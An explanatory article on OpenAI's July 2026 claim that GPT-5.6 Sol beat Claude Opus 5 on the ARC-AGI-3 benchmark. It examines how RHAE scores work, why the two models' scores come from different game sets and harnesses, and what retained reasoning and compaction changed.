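# OpenAI's July 2026 claim that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3

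## What OpenAI said and what the test is

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, or standard test, for AI models, made up of small turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out alone. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. In July the foundation gave GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model, a score of 7.8% and Claude Opus 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, 30.2%. On 29 July OpenAI reported that Sol had scored 38.3% with two settings switched on. The news site The Decoder presented the new score as a win over Opus 5 in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Whether Sol beat Opus 5 depends on how each score was produced.

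### The benchmark and its makers

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 with a paper arguing that intelligence is best measured by how efficiently a system picks up new skills. In that test and the harder ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize in 2024. It runs prize competitions on the benchmarks, tests commercial models itself, and publishes their scores.

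The puzzles became interactive in the third version, so a player gets information only by acting, whereas the older tests provide examples. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation names four abilities it wanted to test: exploring an unfamiliar setting, forming a model of how it works, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it.

### What a player sees and does

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player takes one action per turn, which, depending on the game, can be one of five key presses, an undo, or a click on a cell. Nothing on the grid moves while the player thinks, so quick reactions don't help. ARC Prize keeps letters, numbers and recognisable pictures out of the games, along with conventions such as green for "go". Humans play on a screen, while AI models receive each frame as text, along with the current level number.

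Every game has several levels. The first is deliberately easy so that players can learn the game without instructions, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public who had never seen it before, and kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

The game code-named LP85 is an example. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter essay from July, quotes ARC Prize's description of how Sol played it. The board holds coloured tiles on horizontal tracks, and a vertical loop also moves tiles around. The player isn't told that these are tracks, which cells respond to a click, or what arrangement of tiles ends the level. By clicking and watching what shifts, the player eventually learns that each horizontal track moves independently, but that turning the loop can disturb a tile the player wanted to leave alone. The solution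 is to move that tile out of the way until it is needed. Sol's notes contained this solution, which was to slide the lower tile one step to the right and then use the loop to move the upper one.

Alberto, who had played the public games, found them unintuitive at first and manageable soon after.

### Public and semi-private games

ARC Prize built 135 games and divided them into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 games in the public set, which shows what the benchmark is like. ARC Prize uses the 55 games in the semi-private set to test commercial models for its official leaderboard. It does not publish these games, but it has to send their frames to the companies' servers during a test, which carries a small risk of a leak. It keeps the remaining 55 games fully private for its competition.

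ARC Prize also made the public games easier than the private ones, for both people and AI, and designed the private games to share few mechanics with the public ones. It did this to keep developers from tuning a system on the public games and then passing off the result as general ability.

### What a harness is

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness sends the model each frame, extracts the chosen action from its reply and passes that action to the game. It also controls how much of the earlier turns the model receives with each new frame.

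The July dispute is about how a harness handles earlier turns. Current models write out private reasoning before they answer, often at length, and a single game can run to hundreds of actions. A harness may keep the reasoning from earlier turns, shorten it or discard it.

In July, ARC Prize's official harness gave every model the same brief prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game and should try to win, and that its "entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so a model could leave notes for later turns by writing them in its visible answer. ARC Prize wanted the same conditions for every company's models so that the scores would reflect the models and not the ingenuity of the people who set them up.

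The word "harness" has two meanings here. In its April 2026 paper, ARC Prize used it for added software that helps a model with a task, and wrote that its official leaderboard would have no harness at all. OpenAI used it more broadly, for whatever connects the model to the game, and ARC Prize has since done so too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, calls the provider-neutral software the Standard harness and introduces a second test condition, the Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model under the Standard harness carries forward the notes it selects, while under the Provider Adapter harness it also keeps its reasoning, with longer conversations condensed. The leaderboard did not yet have the second condition when OpenAI and Anthropic got their July scores.

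### From March to July 2026

ARC Prize announced the benchmark on 25 March 2026. The best commercial model at release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

On 9 July OpenAI made the GPT-5.6 family generally available, with Sol as the largest of three models. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, lists Sol at 7.78% under that date. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives the same score, along with 0.43% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.5, and 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Sol's score was a record at the time, and Sol was the first leading model that ARC Prize had verified as finishing a whole ARC-AGI-3 game.

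The record lasted fifteen days, until ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported on 24 July that Anthropic's new model had scored 30.16%. The model had also finished five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had little time for the test and ran Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one level of reasoning effort, "high". This setting controls how much a model thinks before answering, and "max" is above "high". The Decoder reported that Opus 5 was now far ahead of Sol. OpenAI published its post five days after ARC Prize's result.

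Newer models have since scored far higher than both. ARC Prize lists 99.95% for OpenAI's GPT-6 on 2 September and 100% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. The dispute over the July scores is therefore irrelevant to which company leads now, but it still matters for interpreting any score that depends on a harness.

### Why OpenAI looked into the low score

Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders wrote OpenAI's 29 July post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They started from the contrast between Sol's successes elsewhere and its 7.8% score on simple-looking 2D puzzles, which GPT-5.5 could hardly play at all. Sol had solved long-open mathematical problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory. It had also beaten the commercial games *Pokémon FireRed* and *Slay the Spire* and got through the first stages of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*.

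The commercial games are weaker evidence than they seem. *Pokémon FireRed* is an old game with many guides online, whereas ARC Prize tries to make games that resemble no existing one. A better example from Bigio and Sanders is *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after Sol's knowledge cutoff. In a run by Ethan Mollick, Sol beat one of its randomised daily challenges. But the game is a sequel, and the rules are written on its cards in English. A model could do well at all of these games and still be bad at working out a wordless game from scratch, which is the weakness ARC Prize set out to measure. Sol had also played the commercial games in other harnesses. The mismatch gave OpenAI a reason to investigate, but it could have come from a fault in either the model or the test set-up.

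ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had examined 160 replays and reasoning records from two earlier models. Bigio and Sanders credit that analysis as their inspiration and did the same with some of Sol's attempts. They saw Sol spend a long time on each action and make little progress, and attributed much of this to two features of the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed a size limit.

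### What OpenAI claimed

Bigio and Sanders then ran Sol in their own harness with two settings of OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside software uses its models. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier private thinking available to it, and compaction summarises older material instead of deleting it. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

OpenAI's central claim is that the two settings "tripled scores and cut output tokens by 6x on the public task set". (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write.) Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the settings on, at max effort. The 7.8% that opens the post is ARC Prize's earlier result on the semi-private games, and comparing 38.3% with it would wrongly suggest that the settings multiplied the score by almost five.

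Bigio and Sanders also estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. Based on the experiment, they advise developers to use OpenAI's newer Responses API with both settings. They also advise people who compare models to rely on tests that use these settings, because they say such tests are closest to how ChatGPT and Codex work.

The text of the post doesn't mention Claude, Anthropic or Opus 5. The only AI models it gives overall scores for are OpenAI's own, and the experiment compares Sol with itself. The post refers to other companies' models only once, without naming any, in the caption to a video of a single game. There OpenAI notes that no frontier model on the game's leaderboard had got past the first level, while Sol finished all six in OpenAI's harness.

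### Who set Sol against Opus 5

The explicit comparison with Opus 5 appears in the press coverage. The Decoder's headline attributes the claim that Sol "beats Opus 5" to OpenAI, and the article gives scores of 38.3% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. The article also reproduces an OpenAI chart, but according to the caption, the chart shows Sol's scores in two harnesses, so it doesn't support the headline.

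The Decoder cites OpenAI "via X" as its source, so someone at the company may have made the comparison on social media. If so, the claim would be that person's. Bigio and Sanders did not make the comparison in their post, and ARC Prize's results show the opposite order, with Sol at 7.78% and Opus 5 at 30.16%.

OpenAI still shares responsibility with the press for the comparison. It published its score of 38.3% five days after a competitor had set a record of 30.2% on the same benchmark, and it advised people comparing models to use the settings behind its higher score. Many readers would compare the two numbers even without a headline. The narrower claim, that two settings roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games, can be right even if the comparison with Opus 5 does not hold.

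To accept that Sol beat Opus 5, a reader needs answers to six questions:

1. What does a percentage on ARC-AGI-3 measure, given that it depends on how many actions a player needs and not only on how many games it finishes?
2. Do 38.3% and 30.2% come from the same games?
3. What did the two settings change in the way Sol played?
4. Did Opus 5 have equal terms, both in what its harness kept from earlier turns and in reasoning effort?
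5. Do ARC Prize's rules allow the settings that OpenAI switched on?
6. Which wording of the result does the evidence support, and how close did the press come to it?

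## How to read an ARC-AGI-3 score

An ARC-AGI-3 score is a percentage that depends on how many levels a player finishes and how many actions those levels take, compared with people who were also new to the game. ARC Prize calls the measure Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can do any amount of reasoning and make any number of tool calls before a move without losing points. The sixfold reduction in output tokens that OpenAI reported therefore has no direct effect on Sol's score.

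### The formula

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* starts with the single level. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the player finishes it in *a* actions, then:

> level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A player who matches the baseline gets 100% for the level. One who takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one who takes ten times as many gets 1%. A player who doesn't finish the level gets nothing. A player reaches the maximum score for a level by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. This cap keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result.

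The game score is an average of the level scores weighted by level number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. The game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the player finished. *Witness* (2026), which introduces another collection of puzzle games and borrows the metric, explains that because of this cap, a fast level can make up for a slow one but not for an unsolved one. The final score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

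According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, because a full test can cost tens of thousands of dollars. François Chollet argued in a Hacker News thread on *ARC-AGI-3* that this makes almost no difference to the final score. He is right about the level itself, since finishing it at exactly five times the baseline would score only 4%. But players have to finish a level to reach the next one, so a model stopped on level 3 also loses whatever it might have scored on levels 4 to 6.

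### The human baseline in July 2026

Descriptions of the baseline differ because ARC Prize changed it. At release, the baseline was the second-lowest number of actions among the ten people who tried a game, and an early article in The Decoder described it that way. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the switch to the median player to 14 April. ARC Prize also raised the maximum level score from 1.0 to 1.15 that day. The median was the baseline when both July scores came out. *Tycho* (2026), a July paper on an agent built for the benchmark, also uses it.

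The baseline for a level is the "upper median" number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize ranks these people by how many actions they took and uses the middle person's count, or the higher of the middle two counts if an even number of people finished. With four finishers, the baseline is the third-lowest count. People who didn't complete the level are left out.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the April changes. First, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest possible number of actions out of reach, which lowered the player's score a lot if the baseline was very fast. Second, some testers who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one still scored below 100%, because the old maximum gave them no credit for the fast levels. ARC Prize estimated that the changes raised both human and AI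 scores by about half a percentage point.

### A worked example

Take a game with six levels. The weights are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which add up to 21.

| How the player does | Calculation | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes all six levels with the baseline number of actions | 21 / 21 | 100% |
| Finishes all six levels with twice the baseline | 0.25 × 21 / 21 | 25% |
| Finishes levels 1 to 3 with the baseline, then gets stuck | (1 + 2 + 3) / 21 | 28.6% |
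| Finishes levels 1 to 3 with half the baseline, then gets stuck | 1.15 × 6 / 21, reduced to the ceiling of 6 / 21 | 28.6% |
| Finishes levels 1 to 4 with the baseline, then gets stuck | (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 21 | 47.6% |

The player who finished the whole game at twice the baseline worked out all of its rules, though slowly. That player still scores lower, by less than four points, than the one who played efficiently through level 3 but never solved the harder half.

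Real results show the same thing. *Memento 3* (2026) collects official scorecards for several agents on the 25 public games. An agent called DreamTeam finished only 6 of the games but scored 38.1%, almost exactly Sol's figure. OPINE-World finished 20 games, one more than NOOA, but scored 78.4% to NOOA's 85.1%. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.4 solved 8 games and scored 41.29%.

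The score also differs from the percentage of levels cleared. An agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, or 78%, but scored 59.4%. It needed only 77% of the baseline actions on the median cleared level, but the levels an agent fails to reach are always the last ones in a game, which carry the most weight.

### What 38.3% and 30.2% can mean

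The eight-point gap between Sol's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2% in July could reflect a difference in efficiency or in the number of games solved, so the scores should not be read as percentages of games solved. If both models finished every level at a steady pace, Sol would have taken about 1.6 times the baseline number of actions and Opus 5 about 1.8 times, and the whole gap would come from Sol using 11% fewer actions. If each model instead matched the baseline in every game it solved and completed no levels in the others, the same gap on a set of 25 games would mean that Sol solved two more games.

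Some evidence suggests which of these is closer to the truth. Before the release, ARC Prize expected that AI models would need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. After testing GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported instead that once frontier models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as humans do. Opus 5 seems to fit this pattern, since The Decoder reported that it played four of its five newly solved games at or above human level. It probably lost most of its points on levels it never finished, although five games are a small sample and all come from the public set.

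Sol's score alone can't show whether it got further than Opus 5 or completed levels in fewer actions. OpenAI's post doesn't say how many games or levels Sol finished, or how many actions it took.

Because of the square, a player who finishes the same levels with 42% fewer actions triples its score, provided that no level reaches the maximum. OpenAI's claim that the settings "tripled scores" therefore doesn't have to mean that the model finished three times as many levels or games.

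### The average human tester

OpenAI based its estimate of 48% for the average human tester on "official gameplay logs" and did not explain its method further. In April, ARC Prize had released 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing the 25 public games, which contain everything needed for such an estimate. The obvious method is to score each person's attempt as if a model had made it, then average the scores. The scores can be averaged over all attempts at once, or within each game first and then across games. One game, LP85, accounts for 54 of the 342 attempts, so it has much more influence on the result if all attempts are averaged at once.

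The estimate is plausible. ARC Prize's table adds up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Averaging the success rates of the 25 games gives 45%. The RHAE average should be fairly close to these figures, because people who gave up partway still earned points for the early levels, while slow finishers lost some.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the environments, its term for games, because at least two testers had to finish each one. This doesn't mean that a typical person can finish every game, so it is consistent with the 48% figure. ARC Prize says that five or more testers typically finished each game, but results varied widely. All ten testers finished R11L, but only 2 of 14 finished BP35.

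ARC Prize's own website can cause this confusion. *Task wa30*, the page for one of the public games, has a table of model scores with a row for "Humans" at 100%, but only 5 of the 14 people who tried that game finished it. The 100% is the scale's reference point, and the average tester did not reach it. Even someone who finishes every level can easily score below 100%, because the baseline is the median among finishers and many finishers are slower than that.

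The test conditions also lowered the human average. Testers had 90 minutes for a series of games. Staff asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30, so some failures may reflect a lack of time or patience. ARC Prize paid testers a $5 bonus for each game they solved and nothing extra for using fewer actions.

Sol's 38.3% is better compared with the 48% than with the 100%. By OpenAI's estimate, Sol with both settings on scored about ten points below the average tester on the public games. The estimate is little help in judging Opus 5's 30.2%, which ARC Prize measured on the harder semi-private games.

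### Why ARC Prize counts actions, and what critics object to

ARC Prize counts actions to measure how efficiently a player learns. A program that tries every option until something works will eventually finish some levels, but it needs far more actions than a player who works out the rules. A player who takes fewer actions also needs less experience of the game and runs fewer risks. People and machines both use actions, unlike computing power, so ARC Prize can compare the two directly. ARC Prize modelled the formula on Success weighted by Path Length, an established metric in robot navigation.

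The squared penalty drew complaints as soon as the benchmark came out. Critics in the Hacker News thread pointed out that a model which solves a level in ten times the human number of actions gets 1%, and that the score doesn't show how many levels a model has completed. ARC Prize's defence is that without the square, a player who takes twice as many actions as a human would still get half the credit, and the score would separate good play from mediocre play less clearly. Squaring is reasonable for judging whether a system has reached human level, but it makes the score less useful for systems far below that level. A model that cuts its actions from ten times the human number to five times gains only three points on a level. Cutting them to two and a half times gains another 12.

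The baseline is also noisy because it comes from few people. Twelve people tried the game SP80 and only two finished it, so the baseline for its sixth and last level is the slower of two people's results. That level makes up 29% of the game score. Squaring magnifies any error, so a baseline that is 20% too high makes a level score below the maximum 44% too high.

*Workspace Optimization* (2026) compares the baseline action totals of 15 public games before and after the April update. The overall total rose by 11%, from 9,215 to 10,253, but the totals for two games fell by more than a fifth. These shifts are partly due to changes in the games themselves, which ARC Prize republished on the same day. Averaging over many games evens out some of the noise in the baselines. Two models that play the same games also face the same baselines, so the noise is more of a problem for claims about human-level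 play than for ranking models on one set of games.

Another objection concerns the weight on later levels. In a six-level game, the last two levels are worth more than half of the score. ARC Prize gives the easy early levels little weight because a player can sometimes finish them by chance. As a result, the score provides little information about weak players. A model that completes only the first level of every six-level game, at the human baseline, scores 4.8%. Because the levels come in a fixed order, a single obstacle in the middle of a game can also cost a player most of the points, even if it could have completed the later levels.

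Runs with the maximum score can still differ in how many actions they took. In *Tycho*, agents running on Sol and on Opus 5 both scored 100% on the public games, but Sol needed 7,766 actions and Opus 5 needed 6,641. This matters little for scores in the thirties. Some papers, such as *VISTA* (2026), now report total actions next to RHAE so that readers can tell apart runs with the same score.

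## Whether the two scores come from the same games

Sol's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.16% come from two sets of games that don't overlap. OpenAI tested Sol on the 25 public games, while ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on the 55 semi-private games. Only ARC Prize can run tests on the semi-private games, so OpenAI could try its own harness only on the public ones.

### The July scores

| Model | Score | Games | Harness | Reasoning effort | Who ran the test |
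|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Semi-private (55) | Official | Max | ARC Prize |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | Public (25) | Official | Max | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | Public (25) | OpenAI's | Max | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Semi-private (55) | Official | High | ARC Prize |

ARC Prize lists the semi-private scores, and OpenAI's post gives the public ones. A table in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) confirms the game set, harness and effort for Opus 5. OpenAI doesn't say who ran the 13.3% test. It may have taken the number from one of the scorecards ARC Prize has published of its own runs on the public games, or repeated the test itself.

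Sol's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.16% differ in every column of the table. Sol's two public scores differ only in the harness and possibly in who ran them, so they can support OpenAI's claim about its settings. On the semi-private games, where both models used the same harness, Opus 5 leads by 22 points despite its lower reasoning effort.

### Opus 5's score on the public games

Opus 5's score on the public games is missing, as ARC Prize's result page for the model gives only the semi-private score. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, models had by then solved six of the public games, including the five that Opus 5 was the first to finish.

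These facts give a rough minimum for Opus 5's score. Each of the 25 games is worth four points of the total. If Opus 5 scored about 100% on each of the four new games that it played at or above human level, those games gave it about 16 points, which is more than Sol's 13.3% in the official harness. To match 38.3%, Opus 5 would have needed an average of about 27% on the other 21 games. A player gets roughly that much for finishing the first three levels of a six-level game at the human baseline. Opus 5 may have done this, but the number of finished games isn't enough to tell.

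Researchers have since tested both models on the same public games with the same harness. In *VISTA*, Opus 5 scored 100.00% with 7,302 actions, and Sol scored 99.00% with 9,126. Both models scored 100% in *Tycho*. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) tested a harness in which the model writes small programs to predict how a game will behave. Counting each game once per model, 48 of the 50 results were 100%.

Opus 5 is level or slightly ahead in these comparisons, but they can't replace the missing July score. Their harnesses give a model far more help than the official harness does, and almost every score is at the ceiling. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* also notes that the *Kepler* scores come from final replays after development on the same games, without the official limit on actions per level. Wu concludes that a public-set score alone now does little to distinguish systems.

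### Which set is harder

ARC Prize has given opposite answers to this question. In its April paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, it called the public set "materially easier than the private set", which then included the semi-private games, and gave this as one reason for never putting public scores on its official leaderboard. In a 1 June thread, which szatkus1 (2026) shared on Hacker News in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, ARC Prize said it had designed the public games to be easier, to explain why Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had scored 4.9% on them and about 1.5% on the semi-private games.

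ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. When outside developers ask ARC Prize to verify a result, it expects their semi-private score to be higher than their public score, and it accepts the semi-private score if the two are within 15 points of each other.

ARC Prize doesn't explain the reversal. It may have changed its mind after testing stronger models, or the sentence may be a mistake. Other parts of the policy fit ARC-AGI-3 badly. One rule limits a semi-private run to $10,000, but according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the July runs cost $20,700 for Opus 5 and $25,100 for Sol. The policy also treats a shrinking gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign that the semi-private games have leaked. This only makes sense if public scores are normally higher, since a leak would otherwise widen the gap.

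The scores from that summer fit the April description. In the official harness, Sol scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones, and Opus 4.8 scored more than three times as high. All four scores are low, so a few early levels could account for much of the difference, but they are still better evidence about models of that period than a later statement without any figures. Sol would therefore probably have scored below 38.3% on the semi-private games with the same settings.

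The 15-point margin matters whichever set is harder, because ARC Prize accepts a gap that large between one system's scores on the two sets, and Sol and Opus 5 are only eight points apart.

### What Sol might have scored on the semi-private games

ARC Prize's list of results still shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and has no score for Sol with OpenAI's settings. The calculations below only illustrate what that score might be. They assume that the difference between the two sets in the official harness carries over to OpenAI's harness.

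| Assumption | Calculation | Sol's estimated semi-private score | Compared with Opus 5's 30.16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol's ratio between the sets stays the same | 38.3 × 7.78 / 13.3 | 22.4% | Lower |
| Sol's difference in points stays the same | 38.3 − 5.5 | 32.8% | Higher |
| Sol has the same ratio as Opus 4.8 | 38.3 × 1.5 / 4.9 | 11.7% | Lower |
| Sol has the same difference as Opus 4.8 | 38.3 − 3.4 | 34.9% | Higher |

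Which model ranks higher depends on whether the ratio or the difference between public and semi-private scores is the same for both models, and nobody has tested either assumption. Neither can hold for all scores. If Sol's ratio always held, a perfect public score would correspond to 58% on the semi-private games, but ARC Prize measured 99.9% there for GPT-6 Astra in September. If Sol's difference of 5.5 points always held, Opus 4.8's public score of 4.9% would correspond to a negative semi-private score.

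A compromise is to keep the odds ratio constant, where a score of 20% counts as odds of 20 to 80. This method can't produce a score below zero or above 100%. It gives Sol about 25%, which is below Opus 5, but there is no particular reason to expect ARC-AGI-3 scores to follow this pattern either.

To match Opus 5, Sol's score on the semi-private games would have to be at least 79% of its public score. In the official harness, it was 58%. If the current policy is right about the difficulty of the two sets, Sol would score more than 38.3% on the semi-private games and beat Opus 5 comfortably.

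The settings could also help more on one set than on the other. Harder games may take more turns, and the official harness then deletes more of what the model has seen, so Sol could gain more from keeping it. But some semi-private games may have rules that Sol can't work out however much it remembers. Similar features helped Astra a lot on the semi-private games in the September tests. At max effort, it scored 62.7% in the provider-neutral harness and 98.6% in the one that retained its reasoning and used compaction. But Astra is a much stronger model than Sol, so its gain is a poor guide to the size of Sol's.

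### How much chance could matter

A gap of eight points equals two complete games out of 25, so the choice of games matters a lot. The standard error is roughly how far a score on a limited number of games tends to be from the score on a very large number of similar ones. If models got either full marks or nothing on each game, the standard error would be about 10 points for Sol's 38.3%, about 6 points for Opus 5's 30.16%, and about 12 points for the difference between them. Models also get partial scores, which makes the true standard errors smaller, but a gap of eight points could still easily be due to chance. Much of this uncertainty would disappear if both models played the same games, because an unusually hard game would tend to lower both scores.

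The same model can also get different scores on the same games. One lucky early guess about the rules can open up several levels. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, which is understandable when a run costs over $20,000. OpenAI doesn't report an error range or how many runs its scores are based on. The run-to-run variation is therefore unknown for all four July scores.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) provides some evidence on how small changes to a harness affect scores. Rodionov's agent played the 25 public games with Sol and GPT-5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. One version of the prompt told the model to continue until it had finished the task. The other told it to stop and report whenever it was unsure. When it stopped, a script told it to carry on. The second version raised the average score by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and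 effort.

Changing one instruction can thus shift the score by almost as much as the gap between 38.3% and 30.16%. But each of Rodionov's averages comes from only two or three full runs, so part of the difference may be luck. The agent could also write and run programs, which the official harness doesn't allow.

ARC Prize's September results for Astra are another reason for caution about single runs. In the provider-neutral harness, the model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% at low effort and 38.6% at medium. The drop at low effort may be real, since with reasoning off the model may do more of its thinking in its visible replies, which that harness carries over to the next turn. It may also be chance, and one run at each setting isn't enough to tell.

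### Familiarity with the public games

Tuning a system to the public games is called overfitting. ARC Prize showed the extreme case with a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. It also tested a harness that Duke University researchers had developed using three of the games. With this harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other public game but stayed at 0% on another. Large gains on some games may therefore not carry over to the rest.

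Public games carry other risks too. Wu had to throw out a perfect run because the games' source code had leaked to the agent. According to *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, ARC Prize's report on the first prizes in its 2026 competition, one winner found that tests on the public games did not reliably predict results on the competition leaderboard, which uses hidden games. That entry was based on a much weaker model than Sol, so the finding may not apply here.

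OpenAI's harness is less likely to be overfitted to ARC-AGI-3 than a custom-built agent. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about the benchmark, and OpenAI already used both in its products. Both settings are either on or off, which also leaves little room for tuning. But OpenAI looked at some of Sol's attempts at the benchmark before changing the harness, and its post has no results for the new harness on games outside the public set.

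The public games may also have been in the models' training data. ARC Prize released them in March, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Opus 5. OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether Sol was trained on them. Training on the public games could inflate a score on those games, such as Sol's 38.3%, but would help much less on the semi-private games, which share few mechanics with them.

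Training on many similar puzzles could raise scores on both sets. The Decoder suggested, without direct evidence, that Anthropic might have done this with Opus 5. It cited results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark, where Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did well on a Witness puzzle with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on data from the same genre. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one weak result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness more broadly, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

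## What the two settings changed for GPT-5.6 Sol

The two settings let Sol use more of its earlier play. Comparing one turn in each harness shows how this could nearly triple a score.

### One turn in the official harness

At the start of each turn, the harness sends the model the current frame as text, or several frames if the last action set off an animation (up to seven per action, according to *VISTA*). The harness also sends the earlier conversation, which consists of past frames and the model's replies.

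The model then reasons in private, using anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. Next it writes a visible reply, which must contain an action. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the reply can be ordinary text that names the action or a short piece of structured data containing exactly one action. Anything else the model writes in an ordinary text reply can serve as a note to itself.

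The harness passes the model's action to the game, adds its reply to the conversation and discards its reasoning. On the next turn, the model can see what it did and any note it wrote in its reply, but not the rest of its thinking. If Sol uses thousands of tokens to work out that a certain key rotates a container, but replies with only the name of the key, it has to work this out again from the frames on the next turn.

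Notes last longer than reasoning, but once the conversation passes 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages along with any notes in them. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, points out that a fact therefore stays in view only if the model keeps restating it in later replies. In its April prompt, ARC Prize told the model that its replies would carry over, but didn't mention that old ones would later be deleted. By September, ARC Prize was explicitly inviting the model to include any context to carry forward.

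### How much history fits in 175,000 characters

A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. If the harness writes one character per cell and a line break after each row, a frame is 4,160 characters long, and 42 frames fit within the limit. With a comma or space between cells, a frame would be about twice as long, and only 21 would fit.

Two published figures suggest that the text format used one character per cell. *VISTA* gives the length of a text frame as roughly 4,000 tokens, and OpenAI reports that its models read the grids at one token per character. If both used the same text format, a frame contains about 4,000 characters.

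The model may remember fewer than 42 turns if its notes are long or if actions return several frames. Six actions that return seven frames each are enough to reach the 175,000-character limit. Lencevicius's experiments on four public games suggest that this happens often. The experiments used a limit of 175,000 tokens, which takes longer to reach, but the harness still had to summarise the conversation about every six actions.

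In the official harness, Sol took 10,619 actions on the 25 public games, or about 425 per game. By the end of an average game, it could see at most the last tenth of its moves, and possibly only the last few.

### The same turn in OpenAI's harness

In OpenAI's harness, Sol also receives a frame, reasons and replies with an action, but the next request is different. OpenAI's Responses API gives every response an ID. When the harness sends a new frame with the previous response's ID, the API itself supplies the earlier conversation.

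By default, this includes the reasoning from all earlier turns for GPT-5.6, but only the reasoning from the current turn for earlier models, according to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6. A developer can also manage the history by hand, but then has to send back every item the model produced. OpenAI's documentation on conversations says these items include the reasoning in encrypted form, which the model can use but the developer can't read. Enabling the setting, as the post calls it, therefore mostly meant connecting Sol to the game through the Responses API and passing along the ID.

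When the conversation gets too long, compaction has the API replace older material with a summary, and the game continues. Developers can set a threshold that triggers this automatically, or request it separately through the function described in OpenAI's *Compact a response*. A summary may lose a tile's exact position from 200 moves ago but can keep the rule Sol learned from it. With rolling truncation, the rule is lost once the harness deletes the last message that mentions it.

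OpenAI says truncation has a second drawback. Because it deletes only the oldest messages, the context window (the text a model can take in at once) stays nearly full for much of the game, which can slightly impair performance. Compaction frees most of the window each time it runs.

OpenAI's harness has a limit of 175,000 tokens, rather than 175,000 characters. In ordinary English, a token covers several characters, so the token limit would hold far more text. OpenAI calls the two limits "quite similar" because almost all of the text consists of grids, where each character is one token. This is reasonable for the frames, but the two windows hold different material. Notes take up less of a token limit than of a character limit, but OpenAI's harness also retains reasoning, which fills space that the official harness leaves free.

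### What OpenAI measured

The two settings raised Sol's public score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a paper on the agent framework NOOA, attributes the 13.3% to ARC Prize's evaluation. OpenAI therefore probably compared a run by ARC Prize with one of its own.

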